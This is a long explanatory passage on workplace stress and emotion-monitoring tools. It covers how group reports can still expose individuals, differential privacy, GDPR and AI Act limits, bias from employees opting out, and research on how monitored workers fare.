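A minimum group size of five is a convention that does not guarantee anonymity. In *Viva Insights Privacy Policies*, an earlier thread on Microsoft's forum, Sanjanaa_Ellur (2021) posted an explanation that groups of fewer than ten might reveal something about individuals. For example, a manager who knows who was on holiday could compare that with changes in the average.

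Protection also depends on whether the minimum group size applies to every subgroup shown. In Workplace Analytics, an older Microsoft product, it applied to the whole group behind a bar chart of working patterns but not to each bar, so a bar could represent a single employee. Microsoft defends this in *Privacy considerations for Viva Insights* on the grounds that the viewer can't tell which part of the workforce that employee belongs to. But a manager who already knows that only one person works until midnight would recognise that person's bar.

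### Recovering one person's score by subtraction

Suppose a dashboard shows that ten employees have an average stress score of 5.0. One of them, Priya, opts out, and the next report gives an average of 4.6 for the other nine. Ten scores that average 5.0 add up to 50, and nine that average 4.6 add up to 41.4. If the nine scores have not changed, Priya's was

10 × 5.0 − 9 × 4.6 = 8.6

Both groups are well above the minimum of five, so the tool would show both averages. Priya's attempt to keep her score private has revealed that it is high.

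In practice the answer would be less exact. If the other nine had each become 0.2 points calmer between the two reports, Priya's score would have been 6.8. Even if their scores had stayed the same, with averages rounded to one decimal place hers could be anywhere from about 7.7 to 9.5, which is still clearly high. If the tool rounded to whole numbers, it would show 5 both times and the manager would learn nothing about her score.

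Viva Insights avoids this leak because its opt-out does not apply to group results. Employees who opt out are removed from the analysts' row-by-row tables of working patterns but still count towards the averages. This overrides part of their choice, but it means no one can work out their figures by comparing the averages before and after they opt out. It doesn't help when someone resigns or moves to another team, because that also changes the average.

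A manager can also work out one person's score from a single report by subtracting the other employees' results from the total. *Confidentiality Protections in Reporting*, a help page by Ellis from the survey company Culture Amp, gives the example of a company with seven respondents in the technology team and one in the legal team. The company scores 85% overall and the technology team scores 90%. The tool hides the legal team's score, but anyone who knows the team sizes can calculate from the other two scores that its one respondent scored 50%.

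Survey companies reduce this risk by hiding a second group along with the first. Culture Amp's recommended setting hides a second group only when the first has one member, so a manager may still be able to work out the average for a hidden group of two. Either member of that group could then use the average and their own answer to work out their colleague's.

Microsoft's survey product, Viva Glint, shows scores only for groups with at least five responses and comments only for groups with at least ten. It also hides the next smallest group until the hidden groups contain at least two responses in total. Microsoft's *Understand Viva Glint confidentiality and suppression in reports* describes an exception for groups with 400 or more responses. The exception is reasonable if the report rounds its results, because one person can shift the average of 400 people by at most a quarter of a point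 on a 100-point scale.

The employer can weaken these protections. According to Microsoft's *Manage Viva Glint confidentiality thresholds*, it can lower the minimum from five to three and the required number of hidden responses from two to one. If only one response has to be hidden, the tool can hide a single person and nobody else, so subtraction again reveals that person's responses.

### When everyone has the same score

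A group result can sometimes reveal individual ratings on its own. If a report rates all eight members of a team as highly stressed, the manager knows each person's rating. An average can reveal nearly as much. If ten people average 9.8 out of 10, nobody can have scored below 8, because the group's total is only two points short of the maximum.

Raising the minimum group size makes such results rarer but doesn't remove the problem, since a whole department can be overloaded at once. A tool could instead report extreme results as "over 80%", so the manager would know to act but couldn't confirm anyone's rating. The manager could still guess that any particular employee was probably stressed.

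### Differential privacy

A stronger safeguard is to add random noise to each result before anyone sees it. Differential privacy limits how much a result can depend on one person. Replacing Priya's score with any other possible score can change the probability of publishing a given result by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.72 and ε (epsilon) is a number the designer chooses. At an ε of 0.1 the factor is 1.1, so a given result is almost equally likely whatever Priya scored. At 1 it is 2.7, and at 10 it is about 22,000, which is hardly a limit.

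For an average of n scores between 0 and 10, with n fixed, changing one score can move the result by at most 10/n. A standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, a curve with a sharp peak at zero. Its scale, which is also the average size of the noise, is

scale = 10 / (n × ε)

At an ε of 1, the noise scale is 1.0 for ten people and 0.1 for a hundred. The noise stays within three times its scale about 95% of the time, so a department of 100 with a true average of 5.0 would usually get a published figure between 4.7 and 5.3. For a team of ten with the same average, the range would be 2 to 8, which is too wide to distinguish a relaxed team from an overworked one.

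The noise prevents the manager from working out Priya's score by subtraction. The manager would have to multiply the first average by ten and the second by nine to get the totals, which multiplies the noise as well. Each total would then be wrong by ten points on average, as much as the whole range of possible scores.

A single report is thus quite safe, but stress dashboards typically produce a new one every week. *Sublinear Space Graph Algorithms in the Continual Release Model* (2024), a computer science paper, states that in the worst case, the reports' ε values add up if the same people contribute each time. After a year of weekly reports at an ε of 1, the worst-case total is 52. One person's data could then change the probability of a result by a factor with 23 digits, which makes the guarantee meaningless. A manager could also average the 52 reports, and if the team's true average had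 stayed the same, most of the noise would cancel out.

The designer could instead fix a total ε of 1 for the whole year and divide it among the reports. The table shows how much noise each report would then need, on the scale from 0 to 10:

| Reports per year | Group of 10 | Group of 100 | Group of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 12 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
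| 52 | 52 | 5.2 | 0.52 |

A quarterly report on a department of 100 would still be useful, but no report on a team of ten would be. Line managers usually want frequent figures for small teams, and the guarantee reduces accuracy most for those figures.

Better algorithms can reduce the noise for some statistics. *The Price of Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* (2021) describes one for running totals, whose error grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the number of records. However, it protects only a single record, and an employee adds a new one every week. Near and Darais warn in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2023 draft, finalised by the American standards agency NIST in 2025) that guarantees with the same ε can't be compared directly if they protect different units. A vendor should therefore state whether its ε covers one week of an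 employee's data or all of it.

Microsoft tells customers that, because of differential privacy, individuals "can never be identified" from the figures that Viva Insights shows to managers. It gives no value for ε alongside that promise or in *Differential privacy*, its guide to an older version of the product. Without ε, the unit of privacy and the number of reports, a customer can't judge how strong the protection is. "Never" is also too strong, because differential privacy limits probabilities and does not rule anything out.

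Differential privacy allows some inferences that employees may dislike. If a department of 1,000 averages 9.6 for stress, a manager can conclude that almost any member is highly stressed. The method permits this because the manager would have reached the same conclusion without that member's data. It also protects only the published results, as Near and Darais point out, so it does not help if the stored scores leak.

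### Who holds the individual scores?

An employer can't leak or misuse scores it can't access. The table compares an ordinary dashboard with three arrangements meant to prevent that access.

| Arrangement | Who holds individual data | What the employer could still recover |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's dashboard with a minimum group size | The employer or its vendor | All scores, if it has access to the underlying data; otherwise some, by subtraction |
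| Processing on the employee's device | The employee | Very little from well-protected totals; everything, if it can inspect the device |
| Outside custodian | The custodian | Some scores by subtraction, unless the custodian adds noise; more if the contract allows it |
| Anonymous survey | Nobody can link answers to names | Answers from people in small groups or with recognisable comments |

If employees' devices send their scores to a server for averaging, the server has the individual data. Each device can add noise first, but this makes the result much less accurate. With the privacy parameter ε set to 1, a company would need about 10,000 employees to get an average as precise as a trusted custodian could calculate from 100. Cryptographic methods can avoid much of this loss by letting the server receive only the total, though the total still needs some noise.

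Private results aren't always kept on the employee's device. Viva Insights shows each employee personal statistics that nobody else can see, but it calculates and stores them in the employee's online mailbox, according to Microsoft's *Privacy guide for Personal Insights*. The underlying email and meeting records remain on systems the employer runs, so an employer determined to get individual figures could analyse those records with another product.

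An outside custodian can produce more accurate results than devices that add noise to the scores, because it works with the real ones. Its contract should prohibit requests for names and set a minimum group size in advance, so that a manager can't order a report on "staff in Leeds who returned from leave in May".

Anonymous surveys collect the least data, since employees supply only the answers they choose to give. But many staff surveys are only confidential, which means the survey company knows who gave which answer and promises not to tell. Viva Glint also lets employers run "identifiable" surveys, in which they can see each person's answers. Microsoft's *How Viva Glint protects your privacy* includes the statement that tells employees their employer can see their answers. In a truly anonymous survey, nobody can contact a respondent who reports severe distress, so the employer should give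 everyone contact details for a confidential helpline.

### When a group result is anonymous under the GDPR

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted on 7 July, describe data as anonymous if they do not relate to an identified or identifiable person. The public could comment on the draft until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so the final text may differ.

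Removing names is not enough to protect individuals, because inferences from aggregate information can also reveal them, as Fritz and Pfleger (2026), two lawyers commenting on the draft, point out. An annual average for a firm's 500 office staff would almost certainly be anonymous, but the two weekly averages from Priya's team probably would not be, because someone could compare them to work out one person's likely score.

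The answer also depends on who holds the data. The EDPB's draft guidelines follow the Court of Justice's judgment in *EDPS v SRB*, and Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another. A table of coded scores is personal data for a custodian that has the key to the codes. It might be anonymous for an employer with no realistic way to identify anyone. But an employer knows its staff's working hours, holidays and job titles, so it could identify people a stranger could not.

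The employer must follow the GDPR even if the final report is anonymous, because collecting employees' messages, scoring them and calculating the average all involve personal data. It can't necessarily avoid responsibility by hiring a custodian. In 2018, the Court of Justice held that the operator of a Facebook page shared responsibility for the data Facebook collected about visitors, although the operator received only anonymous statistics.

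### Whether group reports escape the bans

The AI Act prohibits employers from inferring the emotions of "a natural person", so it might still allow them to measure a team. The Future of Privacy Forum observes that the Act's definition of emotion recognition appears to cover individuals but not groups. Two of the European Commission's examples suggest where the limit lies.

The European Commission considers the ban to cover the software mentioned earlier that monitors the emotional tone of a team's video calls from voices and images. It doesn't consider the ban to cover a crowd-control system that measures the "general noise and mood level" at a place such as a stadium, because the system doesn't infer the emotions of any particular person.

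The settings differ, but the Commission's reasoning depends on what the software does before it reports a result. According to the Commission, a system that looks for many angry faces in a crowd does infer individuals' emotions, and normally escapes the ban only because it operates outside workplaces and schools. An employer that counted angry faces in an open-plan office would therefore probably break the law, even if it saw only the percentage. Using a sound meter to measure how loud the office was would not break the law, because the meter would not infer any individual's emotions.

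A harder case is a model that computes a single "tension" score from the mixed sound of a meeting, without analysing any one voice. In a meeting of three people, the score reveals a good deal about each of them, and a regulator might treat it as a way round the ban, although a vendor could argue that the model infers nobody's emotions.

California's ban also refers to an individual's emotional state, so a tool that scores each employee and then averages the results would probably break the ban when it scores them. Averaging also doesn't exempt a tool from California's ban on collecting neural data or the Platform Work Directive's ban on processing data about workers' psychological state. Group reporting is therefore most useful to employers for tools outside the bans, such as calendar-based dashboards in the EU.

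### Harm to the whole group

A group result can harm people even if nobody can identify them. If head office withholds a bonus from every branch with an average stress score above 7, employees in a branch at 7.4 lose money whatever their own scores were, and their manager has a reason to tell them to look cheerful on camera. The "union vulnerability index" that California's unions complain about would also work at group level, since an employer can pressure or close a whole site without knowing who wants to organise.

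Small differences between groups may be due to chance. If a tool is typically off by two points for each person, and the errors are independent, the average for a team of ten is typically off by about 0.6. Two equally stressed teams would then differ by at least one point about a quarter of the time. An error shared across the group is worse because averaging doesn't remove it. A face-reading tool that scores one culture's restraint as unhappiness would wrongly rank an office where most people share that culture.

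In the study by Kawakami and colleagues, a participant who directs work on AI ethics worried that employers would explain real patterns wrongly. If menstrual pain lowered some women's scores for a few days a month, an employer might conclude that women cared less about their jobs. Other participants feared that employees would compete over recorded working hours, or would watch what they wrote because they knew software was analysing it. None of these harms requires the employer to identify anyone. However, the participants were reacting to sketches of imaginary tools, so their answers can't show how often such harms occur.

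Employers can prevent some of this by using group results only to examine workload, staffing and schedules, not to set bonuses or decide on closures. Privacy technology can't enforce such a rule, so employees would need it written into a policy or a collective agreement.

### How to test the claim

Independent researchers could test whether group reports protect individuals by trying to infer each person's score from them. With employees' agreement, one team would take a year of reports from a real tool, along with the information managers normally have, such as rosters, holidays and departures. The team would estimate each person's score and compare the estimates with the real scores. A second team would do the same without the reports. If the first team's estimates were more accurate, the difference would measure how much the reports had revealed.

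The researchers should repeat the test for groups of 5, 10, 50 and 100, with and without noise, and check each time whether the reports still show which groups are overloaded. If some combination of group size and noise passed both tests, employers could learn about working conditions without exposing individual scores to managers. If the reports were useful only when they revealed individual scores, an anonymous survey about workload would be the safer choice.

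## What is lost when employees opt out?

When an employee opts out of a stress tool, the employer loses some information about the workforce. A few scattered refusals would do little harm, but the people under most strain may have the most to fear from a score. Someone hiding depression from their manager has more reason to refuse than a colleague who sleeps well and likes the job. Some people also expect the tool to misjudge them. A neurodivergent participant in the Amellio study told Chowdhary and colleagues that such technology frequently didn't work for them and might do more harm than good.

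A firm that lets employees opt out may have data on fewer of them, with the biggest gaps among the people it most wants to help. How much that matters depends on what the firm wants to know.

### A perfect detector with gaps

Take again the firm with 1,000 employees, 100 of them severely strained, but suppose its detector never makes a mistake, so that any error comes from refusals alone. If 30% of the unstrained employees and 60% of the strained ones opt out, the tool covers 630 of the former and 40 of the latter. It reports a rate of

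40 / (630 + 40) ≈ 6%

The measured rate of strain is little more than half the true rate of 10%, and the tool misses 60 of the 100 people under severe strain.

The firm can't correct the figure, because it doesn't know how many of the 330 people who opted out are strained. If none of them are, the true rate is 40 in 1,000, or 4%. If all of them are, it is 370 in 1,000, or 37%. The firm can narrow that range only by making assumptions about people it has no data on.

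The table shows how the result changes with who opts out:

| Who opts out | Employees covered | Strained employees found | Reported rate | Possible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 33% of everyone, at random | 670 | about 67 | about 10% | about 7% to 40% |
| 30% of unstrained, 60% of strained | 670 | 40 | 6% | 4% to 37% |
| 65% of unstrained, 80% of strained | 335 | 20 | 6% | 2% to 69% |
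| 30% of unstrained, 10% of strained | 720 | 90 | 12.5% | 9% to 37% |

If people refused at random, the reported rate would be right on average and usually within 1.3 points of the truth. The firm would lose a little precision, though it would still miss about 33 strained people. But it couldn't tell from the tool's data whether the refusals were random.

Higher participation doesn't necessarily make the reported rate more accurate. The tool reports 6% whether it covers 335 people or 670, because in both cases a strained employee is only four-sevenths as likely to take part as an unstrained one. The reported rate can instead be too high if people who want help are more likely to join.

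### What the firm wants to know

A firm that only wants to know how common severe strain is doesn't need data on everyone. It could pick 200 employees at random and ask them a few questions anonymously. If all of them answered honestly, the margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200) ≈ 0.04

or about four percentage points either way. The survey would typically be off by about two points, half the tool's error, even though it involves fewer than a third as many people.

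Getting everyone to reply is hard. If the people who opted out of the tool also ignored the survey, about 134 would reply, eight of them strained, and the survey would also show 6% strained. But persuading 200 people to answer a few questions is easier than persuading 1,000 to accept months of recording. The firm can give them paid time to reply, and an outside provider can remind those who haven't, without linking names to answers.

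Refusals cause more trouble when a firm compares departments, because a bad manager can increase both strain and distrust. Suppose sales and finance each have 100 employees, with 20 severely strained in sales and 10 in finance. In sales, 15 of the strained employees and 24 of the others opt out. In finance, one strained employee and nine others opt out. The tool would report a rate of 8% in sales (5 of 61) and 10% in finance (9 of 90), so the firm might send help to the wrong department. The firm would learn more from the number of refusals, 39 in sales and 10 in finance.

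To find every strained employee, the firm needs nearly everyone to take part. A random survey of 200 would reach only about 20 of the 100 strained employees, and an anonymous one wouldn't tell the firm who they were. No statistical method can make up for the people who opt out, so full coverage does conflict with employees' autonomy here.

Even so, the tool might not have helped all 60 of the people it misses. Some would turn down help just as they turned down the tool, and others already see a doctor. If 20 would have accepted useful help that they couldn't get elsewhere, then 20 people miss out by opting out.

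*Burnout and the Quantified Workplace* (Adler, Tseng and colleagues, 2022) found the same conflict in an American training programme for resident physicians, who are qualified doctors still learning a speciality. The researchers showed residents and their supervising doctors a mock-up of a dashboard with data on residents' sleep, activity, working time and self-reported burnout. *Personal sensing at work* (Fleischman, 2022) reports that residents were open to the idea but hesitated to share their data without an assurance that supervisors would use it to improve their wellbeing. Higher participation would make it easier to keep residents anonymous, but anonymity would prevent supervisors from identifying who was struggling.

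When employees opt out, the colleagues who still take part can become easier to identify because their group is smaller. If four people in a team of eight opt out, the four who remain are below the usual minimum group size, so the firm gets no result for that team.

### How many people take part

Many people decline even when researchers rather than their employer would hold the data. In 2018 the Intern Health Study, a US project on first-year medical residents, emailed 5,233 of them and offered a Fitbit and up to $125. *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns* (NeCamp, Sen and colleagues, 2020) reports that 2,134, or 41%, joined. Not all the others refused, since the study required an iPhone and some people probably never read the email.

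In 2023, the same project invited 1,164 iPhone users who had already enrolled to share up to five further, more intrusive kinds of data, including how they typed and how they used messages. *Feasibility and acceptability of collecting passive phone usage and sensor data* (Funk, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 60% agreed to share at least one. The fewest agreed to share the places they visited often, though that request also came last. If the participation rates from both years applied to one workforce, only about 24% of employees would share any of these further data.

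Of those who agreed to share data, 94% were still sharing it two months later. That is encouraging for coverage but weak evidence that they were happy with the arrangement, because the phone kept collecting data unless they switched it off.

People outside the workplace can be even harder to recruit. *Investigating Intervention Components and Exploring States of Receptivity for a Smartphone App* describes a trial that invited 30,000 insured people to use an app promoting physical activity. Only 382 consented. Among 191 people who gave reasons for declining, 18% didn't want to share sensor data and 19% had an incompatible phone. An employer shouldn't assume that everyone who doesn't join has a considered objection.

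The Tesserae project followed 757 American information workers, such as engineers and managers, for a year. Participants wore a Garmin watch, installed a tracking app, put Bluetooth beacons in their homes and offices, and shared data from social media (Mattingly, Gregg and colleagues, 2019, *The Tesserae Project*). Some could earn up to $750 and the rest entered a weekly lottery. Just over halfway through, only 38 had dropped out.

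By the end, the number was 107, or 14%, according to *Predicting Participant Compliance With Fitness Tracker Wearing and Ecological Momentary Assessment Protocols* (Martinez, 2021). Of the 555 people who answered a question about their biggest difficulties in taking part, only 20 mentioned privacy, while 280 mentioned technical problems. But people strongly worried about privacy probably never signed up. The project recruited through workplace emails, message boards and newspaper advertisements, so it can't provide a refusal rate. It shows that well-paid volunteers will tolerate a great deal of monitoring by researchers, but not that a whole workforce would accept it from an employer.

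### Do the people who refuse differ?

People who opt out differ in some respects from those who agree to take part. In the 2023 study by Funk and colleagues, 67% of White doctors agreed to share phone data, compared with 54% of Asian doctors and 52% of those from groups under-represented in medicine. Age and gender made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that experience of discrimination and surveillance may make people more cautious, but they didn't ask participants why they refused. If a firm's employees followed a similar pattern, it would have less data on those with the most reason to distrust it.

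Some evidence suggests that anxious people supply less data. Martinez found that participants who scored higher on neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative feelings, wore their watches less. Each extra point on the scale reduced the odds of having data for a given half-hour by 15%. With one extra point, someone who would otherwise wear the watch 68% of the time, the average in the main group, would wear it about 64% of the time. Supervisors also wore theirs less, perhaps because they were busy.

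A small study of patients found a similar pattern. *The Feasibility of Implementing Remote Measurement Technologies in Psychological Treatment for Depression* tracked 66 people in therapy through phones and Fitbits. Those who were more anxious at the start were more likely to drop out, but the severity of depression made no difference.

The Intern Health Study is more reassuring. NeCamp and colleagues warn that volunteers may differ from other interns, but found that participants' initial characteristics closely resembled those of interns in general. Almost half of the 1,565 interns in their trial had a previous episode of depression, so that history doesn't stop everyone from taking part.

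None of these studies measured strain among the people who refused. Strained employees plausibly opt out more often, especially if a manager could see their scores, but the 60% in the example is an assumption. The gap could be much smaller, or even reversed where people trust whoever holds the data.

### What compulsory monitoring does to the data

Where the law allows it, an employer could try to close the gap in the data left by employees who opt out by making the tool compulsory. Every employee would then be included, but some would behave differently because they knew they were being monitored.

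Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Observer Effect in Social Media Use*, examined this effect in 572 volunteers who shared Facebook posts from an average of 82 months before they joined the study and five months afterwards. The researchers sorted the volunteers into five groups by psychological traits, used each group's earlier posts to predict its posts after joining, and compared the predictions with the actual posts.

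The group described as withdrawn, disagreeable and prone to stress posted 17% more than forecast, but used fewer words expressing anger, anxiety and positive feelings, and referred to themselves less often. Software that looked for distress would have had fewer of these cues to analyze just when it started collecting the posts. Two other groups posted 44% and 26% less than expected in the first two weeks, then gradually moved back towards their usual habits.

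The study's participants had volunteered, and their jobs didn't depend on what they posted. Employees under compulsory monitoring have more reason to hide their feelings, so the effect at work could be larger, but the study can't show by how much. A group with a generally positive outlook also used less emotional language, so a drop in such language doesn't identify the people with something to hide.

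Requiring everyone to take part can make the firm's information worse if enough people mask their feelings. Suppose the tool covers all 1,000 employees, but the 60 strained people who would have opted out appear calm. It finds 40 cases, as many as before, but now reports a rate of 4% instead of 6%. With opt-outs, the firm also knew it was missing data on 330 people, whereas now it appears to have data on everyone.

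Compulsory monitoring would still find more strained people than the voluntary scheme if fewer than 60 of the 100 successfully masked their feelings, and it would give a more accurate rate if fewer than 40 did. So it can still be useful when some employees mask their feelings, but an employer can't assume that monitoring everyone will identify everyone who is strained.

Employees can control some signals more easily than others. They can choose cheerful words in a chat or smile at a webcam. They can't easily fake a night's sleep, but they can take off the watch that measures it. Masking is less of a problem for fatigue cameras, because a driver who is nodding off can hardly choose to keep their eyes open.

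People can also game a tool without hiding any feelings. A device that jiggles the computer mouse makes an absent employee look active, and a call-centre agent who wants an extra break might sigh and pause more often. Employees will try to lower their scores if managers punish high ones, and some will try to raise them if high scores bring quieter shifts. Chowdhary and colleagues argue that a lack of real consent undermines the value of wellbeing data as well as workers' autonomy, and masking and gaming are two ways the data could lose value.

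### Helping people without watching everyone

The simplest alternative is to let employees ask for help. A confidential counselling service collects no data on people who don't use it, but it misses many who need it. According to *A novel modality for real-time measurement of provider happiness*, most stressed physicians don't seek help or adequately look after their wellbeing. *Identifying Mobile Sensing Indicators of Stress-Resilience* (Adler, Tseng and colleagues, 2021) lists reasons medical residents give for not seeking help, including lack of time, a preference for managing alone, and fear that others will find out.

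An employer can make it easier to get help for employees who lack time or fear being singled out. It could offer every employee a short appointment with an outside counsellor during working hours, with the right to cancel. If most people went, attending would no longer single anyone out. The appointments would still miss people who cancelled or said they were fine, but even a perfect detector would find only 40% of strained employees if the other 60% avoided it, and the appointments could easily find more.

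A firm that keeps a voluntary tool can use a survey to estimate how many severely strained employees the tool misses. It could ask 200 randomly chosen employees whether they are severely strained and whether they use the tool. In the example, about 66 of them would be non-users, and 12 of those non-users (18%) would be strained. Applying that rate to all 330 non-users gives about 60 strained people. Adding the 40 found by the tool brings the estimate for the whole firm back to 10%, give or take three points.

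The survey would correct the rate without revealing who the 60 people were. It should report results only for the whole firm, because in a small team the question about using the tool could expose the one person who refused.

The firm could also measure workloads instead of people, using overtime per shift, cases per post, unfilled vacancies and missed breaks. Employees wouldn't have to disclose how they feel, so one person's refusal to do so would leave no gap in the data. Dyrbye, a burnout researcher, told CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, that in data on physicians and other workers, "the more you work, the higher the risk of burnout", whatever the job.

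Suppose 200 of the firm's employees regularly work more than 50 hours a week, including 50 of the 100 who are strained. By cutting those hours, the firm would reach 50 strained employees without identifying any of them, ten more than the perfect detector found. It would also address a likely cause of the strain. Adler and colleagues suggest that anonymised sensor data could similarly guide the directors of training programmes towards changes such as more flexible schedules.

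Workload records also have gaps. They don't show whether a manager is bullying staff, and two people with the same hours may cope very differently, perhaps because one goes home to care for a sick parent. Staff who fear looking slow may leave overtime off their timesheets. If the firm examines each person's hours instead of each shift's, it is monitoring individuals again. Workload data are a good basis for deciding where to add staff, but they can't replace a way for individuals to ask for help.

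### How to measure the loss

Employers that already use voluntary tools could publish how many people they invited, how many joined and how many later left. These counts would show how wide the range of possible rates is. To learn where the true rate falls in that range, independent researchers would have to survey both people who joined and people who refused at several employers, and keep all the answers.

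Researchers should also test whether stronger privacy leads more employees to take part. They could randomly assign some sites a tool that sends its scores to managers, and other sites the same tool with scores sent only to an outside nurse. If many more strained employees joined at the second group of sites, much of the loss attributed to letting employees opt out would be due to managers seeing the scores.

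Researchers could measure masking by asking volunteers privately how strained they felt, then telling a randomly chosen half that their managers would see the tool's results. If the two halves gave similar private answers but the tool scored the informed half as calmer, the difference in scores would show how much strain people were hiding.

Finally, the researchers could ask the strained employees who refused the tool whether they would have accepted help, and follow them for a year to see how many found it elsewhere. The number who wanted help but never got it would be the best measure of what their employers lost by letting them refuse.

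## Does monitoring help or harm the employees watched?

When a tool fails to flag a strained employee, the failure matters only if being flagged would have left that person better off. Someone has to respond to a high score by offering help, and the help has to work. The benefit must also outweigh any stress from monitoring, including among colleagues who needed no help. Researchers know a fair amount about the stress of being monitored, but much less about what happens after a tool produces a score.

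### Monitoring and stress

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) pooled 73 samples with 17,512 people. Its figures are preliminary and cover electronic monitoring in general, such as logging typing speed, filming staff or tracking their location.

Twenty-one of the samples measured stress in both monitored and unmonitored people. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.19 with stress, and the true average probably lies between 0.15 and 0.23. If half the people in a study are monitored and stress follows a bell curve, a correlation of 0.19 means the typical monitored person is more stressed than about 65% of the unmonitored people, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

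Employers gained little from monitoring. Its correlation with how well people did their main tasks was 0.11, and its correlation with overall performance was 0.05, which could be due to chance. When employers gave no reason for the monitoring, task performance did not improve. In a dissertation on monitoring, Siegel describes earlier research more favourably, as finding mostly negative effects on wellbeing but positive effects on performance.

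Few of the pooled studies concerned tools that target thoughts, feelings or physiology, so 0.19 is not an estimate of the effect of emotional inference. Ravid and colleagues class such tools among the most invasive. Software that reads faces for a manager could well cause more stress than a typing log, because employees have to watch their expressions as well as do their work. A score that only the employee sees might cause less stress.

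A Canadian study suggests how monitoring might cause distress. For *Private Eyes, They See Your Every Move*, Glavin, Bierman and Schieman (2024) surveyed 3,508 workers about how much they felt watched at work, regardless of the technology used. Those who felt more watched were more distressed. They also reported more pressure, less control over their work and more violations of their privacy, and these three problems accounted for the whole association.

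The results for job satisfaction were less clear. The same three problems were associated with lower satisfaction, but feeling watched was also separately associated with higher satisfaction, which offset them. Some workers may find monitoring reassuring, for instance because a recording can disprove a false complaint.

A one-time survey can't establish what caused what. A badly run company may both overload its staff and watch them closely, and if so, removing the software would leave most of the distress. Distress can also make people feel more watched. And since the survey covered monitoring in general, it can't show whether a stress score would be better or worse than a camera.

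### What people expect from emotional inference

Recent polls provide little evidence about AI that infers employees' emotions. Isarta's *Workplace surveillance* reports that nearly a third of 38,000 employees in 34 countries told the payroll company ADP that they feel monitored at work. Remote and office staff were equally likely to say so. The figure covers monitoring of any kind, not specifically the analysis of emotions.

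Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues (2023) asked more specific questions in *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*. They had 395 American adults rate their comfort "with your employer using a computer program to automatically detect your emotional states". The program would use either people's speech and writing or their facial expressions. Each question named a purpose, such as diagnosing mental illness earlier. Participants then described in their own words any benefits and risks they saw.

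| Point raised | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 51% |
| Wrong inferences that employers would believe | 36% |
| Unjust decisions about jobs, pay or promotion | 33% |
| No benefit to them at all | 32% |
| More support from the employer | 31% |
| Earlier detection of health problems | 16% |
| Help with workload or performance | 15% |
| A safer workplace | 11% |
| They would change how they act or feel at work | 8% |

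The researchers deliberately oversampled people of colour, transgender and non-binary people, and people with experience of mental illness, so these figures are not national estimates. The figures also reflect only what participants thought to mention. Far more than 8% might have said they would hide their feelings if everyone had been asked directly. The purposes in the earlier questions all sounded beneficial, which may have made the answers more favourable, but a third of participants still saw no benefit to themselves.

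Many of the workers' hopes were about overload. One full-time employee thought a system could alert managers when they were "overrun with work and burnt out". In the interviews by Kawakami and colleagues, a worker whose culture attaches shame to discussing wellbeing said that "half the battle is bringing up the issue", and that an app could raise it for them. Another, who had taken on so many projects to prove themselves that they worked through typhoid, thought a warning might have stopped them.

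The same information could also lead a kind manager to make a bad decision. One of Kawakami's participants imagined losing a new project they wanted because the manager had seen that they already had too much to do. A manager who relied on the employee's own account would at least hear that they wanted the project.

In the survey by Corvite and colleagues, people with mental-health conditions were among both the most hopeful and the most worried. One hoped that a system would notice a relapse of obsessive-compulsive disorder before they did, so that they could act sooner. Another thought it might help people get care without having to ask for it and risk the stigma. But a woman with several conditions said the risk was too great for her, because employers discriminate even though it is illegal. One participant expected that knowing about the analysis "would ironically have a negative effect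 on my mental health".

A disabled participant expected that, if monitored, they would put a "massive amount of energy" into appearing normal, even when alone in the office, and become distracted and unproductive as a result. The tool could therefore harm the people it is meant to help more than it harms their colleagues.

### Workers who have used the tools

Most of these opinions are predictions, so it is valuable to hear from workers who already knew that software was analysing their emotions. For *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 American workers in 2021. Six had such experience, three of them in customer service.

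One of them said that if the software rated her as not "perky enough" on a call, it prompted her with "Hey, we need you to smile more, you got this!" She found the monitoring exhausting. A teacher said that software analysed her voice and face during online lessons as part of her performance measures. She had to control her expression so that the software would not reveal her disagreement with an automated lesson plan. Her employer told teachers that they weren't expressing themselves "the right way" and might not be rehired.

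Sociologists use the term "emotional labour" for producing or suppressing feelings for an employer. Customer service staff already do a lot of it, and Corvite and colleagues cite research that links it to burnout and stress. A tool that marks people down for sounding tired may therefore add to their strain.

Monitoring also damaged trust. A healthcare aide said that she and her colleagues immediately wondered why the organisation didn't trust them. A call-centre worker whose employer analysed webcam recordings described constant worry. He was the only one of the six whose employer had asked for consent, and he considered the request coercive.

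Not everyone rejected every use. A production supervisor who had not knowingly experienced emotion AI accepted that detecting fatigue could prevent accidents around dangerous machinery. She was more worried about software that judged her mood, because people already misread her face as stern when she was happy.

The six people's accounts show that employers have used inferences about employees' emotions to correct and evaluate them. Six people are too few to show how common such experiences are, and the tools may have changed since 2021.

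### Does a high score lead to help?

In the examples from Roemmich and colleagues, an unwelcome score led to correction or suspicion. The call-centre worker described a colleague whose performance review drew partly on video-based emotion tracking. The review suggested that the colleague was dissatisfied, and managers began to doubt whether the colleague was "up to the role". The managers could instead have responded to the score by asking the colleague what was wrong with the job.

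A manager who wants to help may not know how. Kawakami's participants pointed out that tiredness can come from illness, boredom or a teething baby, so a tip about boosting energy may be useless. One feared that an app would send home people who were staying late to avoid an unhappy household. Others thought a message suggesting they were struggling would feel patronising or like "being gaslit" if they knew they were doing well. Participants in every role preferred a tool that put them in touch with a person.

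Some apps direct people to help by asking how they feel, rather than inferring it from sensors. Neurum, a Hong Kong wellbeing app, is one example. If a user's answers indicate severe distress, it automatically gives them crisis hotlines and can arrange care from a clinical psychologist, without going through a manager.

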